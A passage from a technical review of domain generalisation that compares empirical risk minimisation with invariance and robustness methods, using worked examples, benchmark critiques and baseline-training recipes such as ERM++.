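$$R^{*}(f)=\sum_x P^{*}(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The target distribution $P^{*}(x)$ only determines how much each input counts. A predictor that minimises the inner sum for each input is therefore optimal for every target distribution. With enough data and a flexible network, ERM approaches this predictor on the inputs that the source domains cover.

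Zhu and colleagues call this condition a universal Bayes classifier (a Bayes classifier is the predictor with the lowest possible error). They offer it as the reason ERM is hard to beat on image benchmarks.

Their toy example shows why flexibility matters. In one domain the input lies between 0 and 2, and the label changes at 1. In the other it lies between 4 and 6, and the label changes at 5. A linear classifier has only one threshold. If 60% of the data come from the first domain, its best threshold is 1, which misclassifies half of the second domain and gives an overall error of 20%. A linear classifier that also knows the domain can avoid these errors by moving its threshold, and a more flexible classifier can avoid them without knowing the domain.

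Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect on PACS by training linear classifiers on features from frozen pretrained networks, with and without a short description of the image's style, such as "a pencil sketch". The description raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 network, and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one. The gain also shrank with network size in the other two families they tried. This fits their explanation, although accuracies close to 100% leave less room for improvement.

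The argument does not cover cases where the sources contain nothing like the target, because many functions that fit a set of photographs perfectly give different predictions on sketches. A specialised method could still help in those cases by extrapolating better.

### Good features and a bad last layer

A network can fail on the target domain because it never learned the right features, or because its last layer gives them the wrong weights, which is much easier to fix.

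In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images. Suppose a network's features identify the background perfectly and the bird with 90% accuracy. If the two clues are independent given the label, the background favours its label by 19 to 1 and the bird features favour theirs by 9 to 1, so a last layer trained on the pooled data will follow the background whenever they conflict. Refitting only that layer on images in which all four bird-background groups are equally common removes the correlation between background and label. The new layer therefore uses the bird features and is right 90% of the time in every group.

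In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network with ERM, kept its features, and refitted the last layer on a small set with balanced groups. On Waterbirds, the result was competitive with specialised methods that retrain the whole network. Sagawa and colleagues also obtained a large gain on Waterbirds with balanced sampling. Both results suggest that group proportions account for much of ERM's failure.

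Refitting needs examples that break the spurious correlation, such as waterbirds on land, and someone has to label them by group. In domain generalisation, the source domains may contain no such examples. The experiment therefore supports using the features ERM learns, but not the classifier ERM trains on them.

### Colored MNIST worked through

Colored MNIST is simple enough that we can calculate what ERM should do. Because of the label noise, the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains.

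Take the first two as sources, with equal weight. Colour is then right 85% of the time on average. Given the label, errors in shape and colour are independent, so their odds multiply. When the two clues disagree, the odds in favour of the label that colour suggests are

$$\frac{0.85}{0.15}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx 1.9.$$

The best pooled predictor therefore always follows colour. It is right 85% of the time on the sources and 10% of the time on the target. The other two choices of target turn out differently:

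| Colour agrees with label in the target (%) | In the two sources (%) | Average over the sources (%) | Clue that the pooled optimum follows | Expected source accuracy (%) | Expected target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 and 80 | 85 | colour | 85 | 10 |
| 80 | 90 and 10 | 50 | shape | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | 80 and 10 | 45 | shape | 75 | 75 |

The three expected target accuracies average 53.3%. In DomainBed, ERM averages 51.5% with pooled source validation and scores about 10% on the reversed domain, which implies a mean of about 72% on the other two. These measured results are within a few points of the calculated values.

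ERM reaches 75% in the last two rows because it uses shape, and it does so only because the two sources' opposite correlations between colour and label happen to nearly cancel when weighted equally. If more than 81% of the training examples in the middle row came from the reversed source, training on the pooled examples without balancing would favour predicting the opposite of the label that colour suggests, and accuracy on the target would be 20%.

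Anyone who knows how the dataset was made could solve it by removing the colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out this kind of prior knowledge on the two MNIST datasets and use no data augmentation there. Held-out source data don't help either, since a network that ignores colour scores 75% on them and one that follows it scores 85%. IRM does outperform ERM here under oracle selection, which uses the target domain.

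### Why an invariance penalty may not help

IRM should in principle reject colour, because its best weight differs between the first two domains while the best weight for shape is the same in both. Whether the practical version, IRMv1, does so depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. We can compare the pooled optimum with the best predictor that uses only shape, assuming unlimited data and the usual logarithmic loss:

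| Predictor | Loss, summed over the two sources | Squared gradients, summed | IRMv1 objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled optimum | 0.709 | 0.0067 | $0.709+0.0067\,\lambda$ |
| Shape only | 1.125 | 0 | $1.125$ |

The pooled optimum has the lower objective value until $\lambda$ exceeds about 62, so minimising IRMv1 with a weight of 1 or 10 selects the predictor that fails on the target. In a hyperparameter search over small weights, IRMv1 would tie with ERM, and that result would tell us little about invariance.

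A large weight on the invariance constraint isn't enough if the sources are too few or too similar. Suppose two spurious features, A and B, have correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with the label in one source and 0.2 and 0.6 in the other. Each feature is unstable on its own, but if both have the same variance and independent Gaussian noise, their sum is related to the label in exactly the same way in both sources. A network can therefore use the sum and still satisfy the constraint, but it will fail if both correlations turn negative in the target domain.

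*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) concludes that IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard ERM" (quoted in Zhu and colleagues). This conclusion applies to the model of the data that the paper assumes, not to every shift.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, cite Kamath and colleagues (2021) for evidence that practical versions of IRM may miss the invariance they are meant to find. They propose a method that first discards unstable features and then minimises the average loss using the rest. For squared error, they prove that the worst-case risk of ERM exceeds that of their method by at least $c\rho$, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\rho$ limits how far the best predictor in any domain can differ from the stable one. The same lower bound holds for minimising the loss on the worst source domain, as Group DRO does.

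Their proof requires that if the relation between a set of features and the label varies across all possible domains, it also varies visibly across the source domains. The sum of A and B violates this condition. Source data alone cannot confirm that the condition holds, because it concerns unobserved domains.

### Text experiments with a reversed shortcut

IRM can beat ERM by a wide margin when the sources do reveal the unstable feature. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built such conditions into three collections of texts. The tasks were to recognise helpful book reviews, news topics and film genres. They created the spurious correlation in three ways:

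- For label-generated shortcuts, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. The word matched the label in 70% of the examples in one source and 90% in the other.
- For confounding, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- For selection bias, they kept mostly examples in which an existing trait, such as text length, lined up with the label.

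In the test data, the shortcut always indicated the wrong label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ERM, then IRM.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

Both methods trained only a linear classifier on the same frozen language model, so the differences come entirely from how the classifier weighs the same features. This is a favourable setting for IRM. As Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge, a large network that trains all its layers may have enough capacity to satisfy IRM's penalty without becoming more robust.

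On held-out source data, IRM scored between 2.2 and 11.7 points below ERM in all nine settings, so anyone choosing between the two by source accuracy would have picked ERM every time. Grunenwald and colleagues instead chose $\lambda=100$ by accuracy on the reversed data, so their results show what IRM can achieve when it is tuned on the target domain.

The confounding results also look less reliable than the others. In the search for $\lambda$, which covered more noise levels and correlation strengths, ERM beat every version of IRM in all twelve confounding settings listed, leading the best version by 0.9 to 3.3 points. This contradicts the accompanying statement that all versions of IRM outperformed ERM.

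Two further experiments used more natural shortcuts. In the first, models predicted a person's profession from a short biography. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of examples from one training source, 80% from the other, and none of the test examples. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised mean accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%, and accuracy improved for every pair.

In the second, Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, so that Morgan Freeman usually meant a positive review and Adam Sandler a negative one. The test data mixed unmodified reviews with reviews whose added names agreed or disagreed with the label. ERM scored 73.9% overall, while IRM scored 74.5% with $\lambda=10$ and 70.4% with $\lambda=100$. Compared with ERM, the stronger penalty raised accuracy when the name disagreed with the label (67.1% against 57.4%) but lowered it on the unmodified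 reviews (71.6% against 75.9%). Whether IRM is worth using therefore depends on how often the shortcut points to the wrong label after deployment.

### Small gains on the sources, large losses on the target

In Colored MNIST, the feature that ERM should use is a cause of the label, or close to one. It would be easy to conclude that a robust predictor should use only causes. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give a counterexample with three predictors:

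| What the predictor uses | Error in source 1 (%) | Error in source 2 (%) | Error in target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes of the label and an unstable feature | 1 | 4 | 49 |
| The ten causes only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One effect of the label | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A predictor that uses only the causes has an error of 20%, because random noise flips the label that often. In the sources, the unstable feature indicates almost exactly when a flip has occurred, but in the target it is pure noise. ERM chooses the first predictor, whose average source error is 2.5%, over the third, whose average is 4%. Compared with the third, the first predictor's error is 1.5 points lower on the sources but 45 points higher on the target.

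The third predictor does best on the target because the process that produces this effect from the label stays the same. This is hard to tell from the source errors, since the first and third predictors both do slightly worse in the second source than in the first. Jalaldoust and colleagues rely on a causal diagram that shows which processes may change between domains, so their approach replaces ERM's assumption with explicit knowledge about the data, which someone has to supply.

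ERM can also select a poor predictor when no feature reverses, if the goal is acceptable accuracy in every domain. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) compare two predictors. One has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and the other has an error of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. But if the task has two equally common classes, that predictor is no better than guessing in half of the domains.

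ERM reliably prefers the uneven predictor only when there are many source domains. With three equally weighted sources drawn at random, that predictor has the higher average error whenever it does badly on at least two of them, which happens half of the time. With nine sources, the probability that it has the higher average error falls to about 25%.

Dwork and colleagues instead minimise the largest error over the sources. In this example, their rule chooses the steady predictor if at least one source is a bad domain, which happens with probability 87.5% for three sources and 99.8% for nine. More generally, they prove a bound on the share of new domains whose error exceeds the chosen threshold. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of source domains, but it grows with the complexity of the problem, so it gives only a weak guarantee for a benchmark with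 three or four sources.

### When the labelling rule differs between domains

In all these examples, at least one fixed predictor does reasonably well in every domain. Under posterior drift, the best label for the same input can differ between domains, so a predictor that uses only the input cannot always give the best label.

Zhu and colleagues calculate the cost of that compromise. They compare the best predictor that sees only the input with the best one that also sees metadata, meaning a description of the domain. Their result uses two quantities:

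- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels, given any input and any metadata.
- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that two descriptions, drawn independently for the same input, lead to different best labels.

The difference in error is then at least

$$R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{informed}}\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}.$$

For example, suppose two equally common kinds of annotator disagree on 40% of sentences, and each annotator gives the label typical of their kind 90% of the time. The gap $\gamma$ is 0.8. Two random annotators are of different kinds half the time, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the bound is 8 percentage points. The true difference is 16 points, because on the disputed sentences a predictor that doesn't know the annotator is right half the time, while one that does is right 90% of the time.

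The bound requires informative metadata at test time and a clear best label for every combination of input and metadata. It also compares the best possible predictors, so a trained model with limited data may gain less. The bound does not favour IRM, CORAL or Group DRO over ERM, because those methods also predict from the input alone. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to keep the ERM objective and add the metadata to the input.

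The test used sentences that 1,481 annotators had rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Annotators disagreed about 40% of the time. ERM and Group DRO both scored 49.1%, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%. ERM with the annotator's profile added to the sentence scored 90.5%.

That 41-point gain is surprisingly large. The profile lists twelve details, including age, income, region and politics, which together may nearly identify a person. The result would be weaker evidence about new domains if some test annotators had also rated training sentences.

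A second experiment avoids this problem. The model predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews by 1,334 reviewers who did not appear in training. Zhu and colleagues gave it 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. These small gains required unlabelled text from the target domain, which DomainBed's rules do not allow.

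The model must also be able to combine the metadata with the input. In one test on the annotator data, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a classifier on top. Adding the profile raised accuracy from 45.9% to 46.4% with a linear classifier and from 55.1% to 78.5% with a small neural network. A linear classifier can learn that some annotators give higher ratings overall, but not that those annotators read particular sentences differently.

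## Choosing test data on which a better method could win

A specialised method may tie with ERM because it doesn't work, or because the test data left no room for improvement. If one labelling rule holds everywhere and the sources cover the target well, ERM is already close to optimal. A method that removes shortcuts can't help on data where the shortcuts still work. Researchers therefore need to check whether a better method could win on their test data before they tune anything.

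### Accuracy on the line

One warning sign is a tight relation between accuracy on the sources and accuracy on the target. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one distribution and plotted each model's accuracy on data from a shifted distribution against its accuracy on held-out data from the original one. They used more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. On many pairs of datasets the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line, a pattern they call accuracy on the line. The table gives some of their results, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for.

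| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
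| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straight on a transformed scale. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy to $z=\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the line for some dataset is $z_{\text{target}}=z_{\text{source}}-1$. A model with 90% accuracy on the sources should then reach 61% on the target, and a model with 95% should reach 74%. A gain of five points on the sources would therefore come with a gain of thirteen on the target, even if the method did nothing specific to handle the shift.

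On CIFAR-10, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line relating source and target accuracy, but not off it. A specialised method that lands on such a line does no more than extra data or a better network would. If it gives up source accuracy to gain robustness, it will probably lose target accuracy too. On such data, the model with the highest source accuracy also looks the most robust, and ERM optimises source accuracy directly.

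The pattern has exceptions. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. On iWildCam, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch followed different lines, so a single plot of both would be misleading. Miller and colleagues also leave open whether raising source accuracy is the best way to raise target accuracy.

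### The argument that many benchmarks are misspecified

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM's strong record is partly an artefact of the datasets. Researchers use domain generalisation benchmarks to measure robustness to spurious correlations, but on most of them a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the target. Salaudeen et al. call such benchmarks misspecified.

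They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words. The non-causal correlations must reverse in the target, or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

A small calculation shows what "far enough" means. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A stable feature equals $y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every domain. A spurious feature equals $y$ plus independent noise of variance 1 in the sources, and $ky$ plus the same noise in the target. The best predictor on the sources adds the two features with equal weight and is right $\Phi(\sqrt2)=92.1\%$ of the time. On the target its accuracy is

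$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+k}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

while a predictor that uses only the stable feature scores $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ everywhere.

| Strength $k$ of the spurious link in the target | Both features, target accuracy (%) | Stable feature only, target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.2 | 80.2 | 84.1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0 | 84.1 |

Using the stable feature alone beats ERM once $k$ falls below $\sqrt2-1$, about 0.41. It also beats ERM if $k$ stays at 1 but the variance of the spurious feature's noise more than triples. In the row for 0.7, a method that removed the spurious feature would score 4.4 points below ERM, even though the weaker spurious link and ERM's 3.6-point loss make the dataset look like a test of robustness.

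In the same example, the line can disappear. Suppose each model gives the spurious feature a weight between 0 and 1, relative to the stable one. Increasing this weight always raises source accuracy. When $k$ is −1, it also always lowers target accuracy, so the points fall along a descending curve.

Salaudeen and colleagues then audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the image datasets in the audit came from DomainBed and WILDS, and the team also found harmful spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a set of two million online comments. In the same article, Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, gives the example of a set of lung images in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model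 that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, and a test set in which most patients have tubes won't reveal this failure.

The article passes on three recommendations: prefer datasets without accuracy on the line, don't average results across datasets, and look for ways of selecting models that reflect the intended use. The first needs care, because a rising line doesn't prove that a dataset is free of harmful shortcuts. In the example with $k=-1$, suppose that every model weights the two features equally but the models differ in how clearly they detect the stable one. With signal strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, they score 85.6%, 92.1% and 96.1% on the sources and 36.2%, 50.0% and 63.8% on the target. On the transformed scale these points lie exactly on a rising line, although the shortcut has reversed and every model would do better on the target without it. The plot can reveal a shortcut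 only if the models differ in how much they rely on it.

Averaging can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches a target dataset for subsets on which higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the target examples. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall diagnoses did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. These results qualify the charge of misspecification, since a benchmark on which target accuracy rises with source accuracy may still contain the right test cases, which the average hides. The work shares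 its lead author with the original argument, so it is not independent confirmation. Because OODSelect looks for negative correlations, its users should confirm any subset it finds on models that were not used in the search.

The lack of a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is also ambiguous. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to make the correlation negative. A method that removes spurious correlations may not help on such data, even though ERM does badly there.

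*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence that rankings of architectures are stable, but it doesn't establish that the line simply reflects how learning works. Each network learned ImageNot's own correlations, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on one dataset performs when its shortcuts fail on another.

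### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A dataset on which ERM fails may still be a poor test for a particular method, because different shifts call for different remedies. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the training and test distributions, such as pencil lines when the training data contain no sketches. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both distributions but are related to the label differently in each. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses the same division and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

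Let $z$ stand for features that do not cause the label, with density $p$ in the sources and $q$ in the target. Let $\mathcal S$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal T$ the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If drawing style is the only such feature and the target consists entirely of a new style, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. In Colored MNIST with the reversed target, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled sources and 10% of the time in the target. If both colours are equally common, correlation shift is 0.75 and diversity shift is 0.

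Ye and colleagues estimate these quantities for real images by training a network to predict whether a labelled example comes from the sources or the target, then comparing the distributions of its learned features. This requires labelled target data, so it is useful for designing a benchmark but not for choosing a method for an unseen domain.

Most of the datasets they measured are dominated by one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO (photographs of objects in different contexts) have mainly correlation shift. ImageNet-V2 has noticeable correlation shift relative to ImageNet, yet Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracies on the two fall almost perfectly on a line. Correlations can evidently change measurably without becoming harmful, as in the row for 0.7 above.

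The next table shows some of Ye and colleagues' results on the four datasets with diversity shift. Their ranking score adds a point for each dataset where they count a method as better than ERM and subtracts a point for each where they count it as worse.

| Method | PACS (%) | Office-Home (%) | Terra Incognita (%) | Camelyon17 (%) | Average (%) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | +2 |
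| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | 69.7 | +2 |
| SagNet | 81.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 95.0 | 70.4 | +1 |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 70.5 | 0 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 69.5 | 0 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 70.3 | −1 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | 68.9 | −1 |

The ranking score does not reflect the size of the differences. MMD shares first place because it leads ERM by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets, although it trails by 4.3 on the fourth. CORAL gets a point on PACS for a lead of 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.6. By average accuracy, RSC is the only one of the fifteen specialised methods in the full comparison that beats ERM.

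Ye and colleagues report that the ranking changes on the datasets with correlation shift, and that most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two groups. They suggest this as one reason why specialised methods look no better than ERM when researchers average over mixed datasets. The explanation is plausible, but they also selected models differently in the two groups, using pooled source validation for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, and oracle selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA. A method such as IRM, which depends heavily on its penalty weight, could rise in the ranking just because the target data helped to tune it.

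Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, keep the dataset fixed and change the shift. They describe each image by attributes, such as shape and colour, and choose how often each combination occurs in training. If $s$ is the shape to be predicted and $c$ the colour, the training distribution factors as

$$p(s,c)=p(s\mid c)\,p(c).$$

Changing the first factor makes colour a spurious clue to shape. Changing the second makes some colours rare in training (low-data drift) or removes them altogether (unseen data shift). The test data always contain every combination of colour and shape equally often. The study applied this design to six datasets, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam, and trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods.

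Under spurious correlation, CycleGAN gave the most consistent improvement. This network learns to redraw an image with a different attribute, for example a red heart as a blue one. Under low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet gave the most consistent improvement, and most of the domain generalisation methods also gave some improvement. No method was best on all datasets and shifts, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to pick the best one in advance.

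"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" reports clear progress over a standard ERM baseline and contrasts this with DomainBed's results. Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different baselines. The paper's largest gains come from pretraining and data augmentation, which DomainBed's ERM already uses on its photographic datasets. A researcher who wants to test a new objective should give ERM the same pretraining and augmentation, or the comparison will mix their effects with the objective's.

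### The risk of tests built to defeat ERM

If researchers include only datasets on which ERM fails, they may find the best method for a problem that doesn't occur in practice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the correlation reversed. Even then, the specialised methods did much worse than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

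In the toy example above, using both features raises accuracy by eight points when the spurious link holds and lowers it by 34 points when the link reverses. The cautious predictor therefore has the higher average accuracy only if the link reverses in more than 19% of cases after deployment. If the link is reversed in every test example of a benchmark, the cautious predictor will score higher there whether or not reversals are that common after deployment. For a diagnosis, the reversed cases may matter more than their number suggests, which is a reason to report them separately.

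Artificial shortcuts also tend to be simple. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds suit specialised methods because the spurious signal has few dimensions and shifts strongly, while the shifts in DomainBed's other datasets are subtler and involve many dimensions. A method's success at ignoring a digit's colour may therefore be weak evidence that it can ignore how a particular hospital takes its images.

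Small changes to a dataset can decide the result, so its name alone doesn't identify the test. On one version of Colored MNIST, the same paper found target accuracies of 72.0% for IRM and 69.0% for ERM with 500 training examples, and 91.0% and 90.0% with 2,000. On the reversed domain of DomainBed's version, ERM gets only 10%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) changed the source domains. Adding a source in which colour agreed with the label left the reversed domain as hard as before, but adding one in which colour was reversed brought accuracy there much closer to accuracy on the other domains. The sources then contained the shift the target was meant to introduce.

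This concern applies to the standard datasets too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt whether tasks such as recognising cartoons are realistic, or even solvable by training on the source domains. The standard datasets also cover few kinds of shift. NICO++, a collection of 200,000 images, was released with measures of how much the inputs and the labelling rule change between domains. Dong and colleagues note that earlier datasets covered a narrow range on those measures.

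Real events that change a correlation without anyone designing the change are a better source of tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Data from such an event show that the shift can happen and how it affects an ordinary model, though a single event can't show how often similar ones will occur.

### A procedure for choosing the data

Suppose a researcher has a method meant to stop an X-ray model from using chest tubes as a sign of a collapsed lung.

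1. **Name the shift.** "Improves robustness" is too vague to test. The claim here is that the method helps when the link between tubes and collapsed lungs weakens or reverses. It makes no promise about new scanners.

2. **Include data with the shift and data without it.** The first target could contain patients whom doctors X-rayed before treatment, so that those with a collapsed lung have no tube. The second could come from a new hospital where tubes are as common among these patients as in the sources. Ideally the two targets differ in nothing else, as in the experiments of Wiles and colleagues. The second target shows what the method costs when the shortcut still works.

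3. **Check that someone could do better than ERM.** Train a reference model on labelled data from the target, or on data where tubes are equally common among healthy and sick patients. It isn't a competitor, since it uses information the other methods lack. If it does no better than ERM, the dataset leaves little room for a specialised method to win.

4. **Plot target accuracy against source accuracy for many ERM models.** Use the transformed scale, with a separate plot for each target and each important group of patients. Vary the network, the augmentation, the length of training and the balance of the data, so that the models differ in how much they rely on tubes. A tight rising line with the reference model on it suggests that ordinary improvements are all the data can reward. A falling or scattered cloud, or a reference model well above the line, leaves room for the method. Make this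 plot before running the specialised method, and train new ERM models for the final comparison. Otherwise the researcher may have picked a dataset on which ERM merely had unlucky runs.

5. **Write down what would count against the method.** For example, if the reference model beats ERM by 20 points on untreated patients, the researcher might require the method to gain at least five there and to lose no more than one at the new hospital. Missing either threshold counts against the claim. An equal gain on both targets would make the method useful, but it would count against the explanation that it works by ignoring tubes.

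## Training the baseline with the same care as its rivals

Even on well-chosen test data, a specialised method can win only because the researcher trained ERM badly. ERM specifies the objective, but the researcher still has to choose the network, its initial weights, the augmentation, the length of training and which checkpoint to keep. Several of these choices change ERM's accuracy by more than the one or two points that separate most methods.

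### Backbone and augmentation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ERM to train residual networks with 18 and 50 layers (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), each with and without DomainBed's augmentation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Augmentation | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean of these five | Published mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
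| ResNet-18 | yes | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 | 66.6 |

The 3.7-point gain they credit to the larger network is an average that includes zero gain on each of the two MNIST datasets, where DomainBed doesn't use a ResNet. On the other five datasets, the gain is 5.3 points with augmentation and 5.0 without, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM on the same datasets.

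Augmentation adds much less, 0.8 points with ResNet-50 and 0.6 with ResNet-18. Most of the benefit comes from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rises by about five points. Accuracy on Office-Home and DomainNet falls slightly with both networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that the effect is small because the networks had already seen augmented images during pretraining.

Augmentation seems to matter more when a network starts from random weights. Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SimpleDG*, describe their entry in a competition on photographs of objects in varied contexts, whose rules forbade pretrained weights. They improved a ResNet-101 step by step:

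| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 81.2 |
| + random distortions | 82.9 |
| + stronger blending of pairs of images | 84.6 |
| + swapping low-frequency components between images, which changes the style and keeps the content | 85.6 |
| + fine-tuning at twice the resolution | 86.0 |
| + averaging the outputs of several models | 87.9 |

In a separate experiment, they gave the same augmentation to ERM and seven specialised methods. ERM came first at 70.1%, and the others scored between 68.3% and 69.5%. They give no error bars, so ERM's first place means little, but the best and worst methods differed by only 1.8 points, while the additions in the table contributed 6.7 points.

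### The ERM++ recipe

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, assembled a stronger baseline from parts that leave the loss function alone. For a ResNet-50, the recipe is:

1. Start from weights pretrained with AugMix, a procedure that teaches the network to give consistent predictions for an image and distorted versions of it.
2. Set aside 20% of the source data. Train only the new classification layer for 500 steps and keep the pretrained layers frozen, because the large initial errors of a random classifier can damage good features. Then train the whole network.
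3. When accuracy on the held-out source data stops improving, lower the learning rate. Do this twice, and stop at the third plateau or at four times DomainBed's usual number of steps.
4. Retrain from the start on all the source data, including the 20%, with the training length and learning rates found in the first pass.
5. From step 600 onwards, keep a running average of the weights and use it as the final model.

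The network also updates its batch normalisation statistics (the means and variances it uses to rescale features), which many earlier studies froze. All other hyperparameters stay at DomainBed's defaults. Each batch contains the same number of examples from each source domain, so ERM++ is a form of domain-balanced ERM.

ERM++ takes its averaging step from *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit and colleagues, 2022), which averages every copy of the model from one training run. That paper simplified SWAD's procedure, which uses held-out source data to decide which stretch of training to average over.

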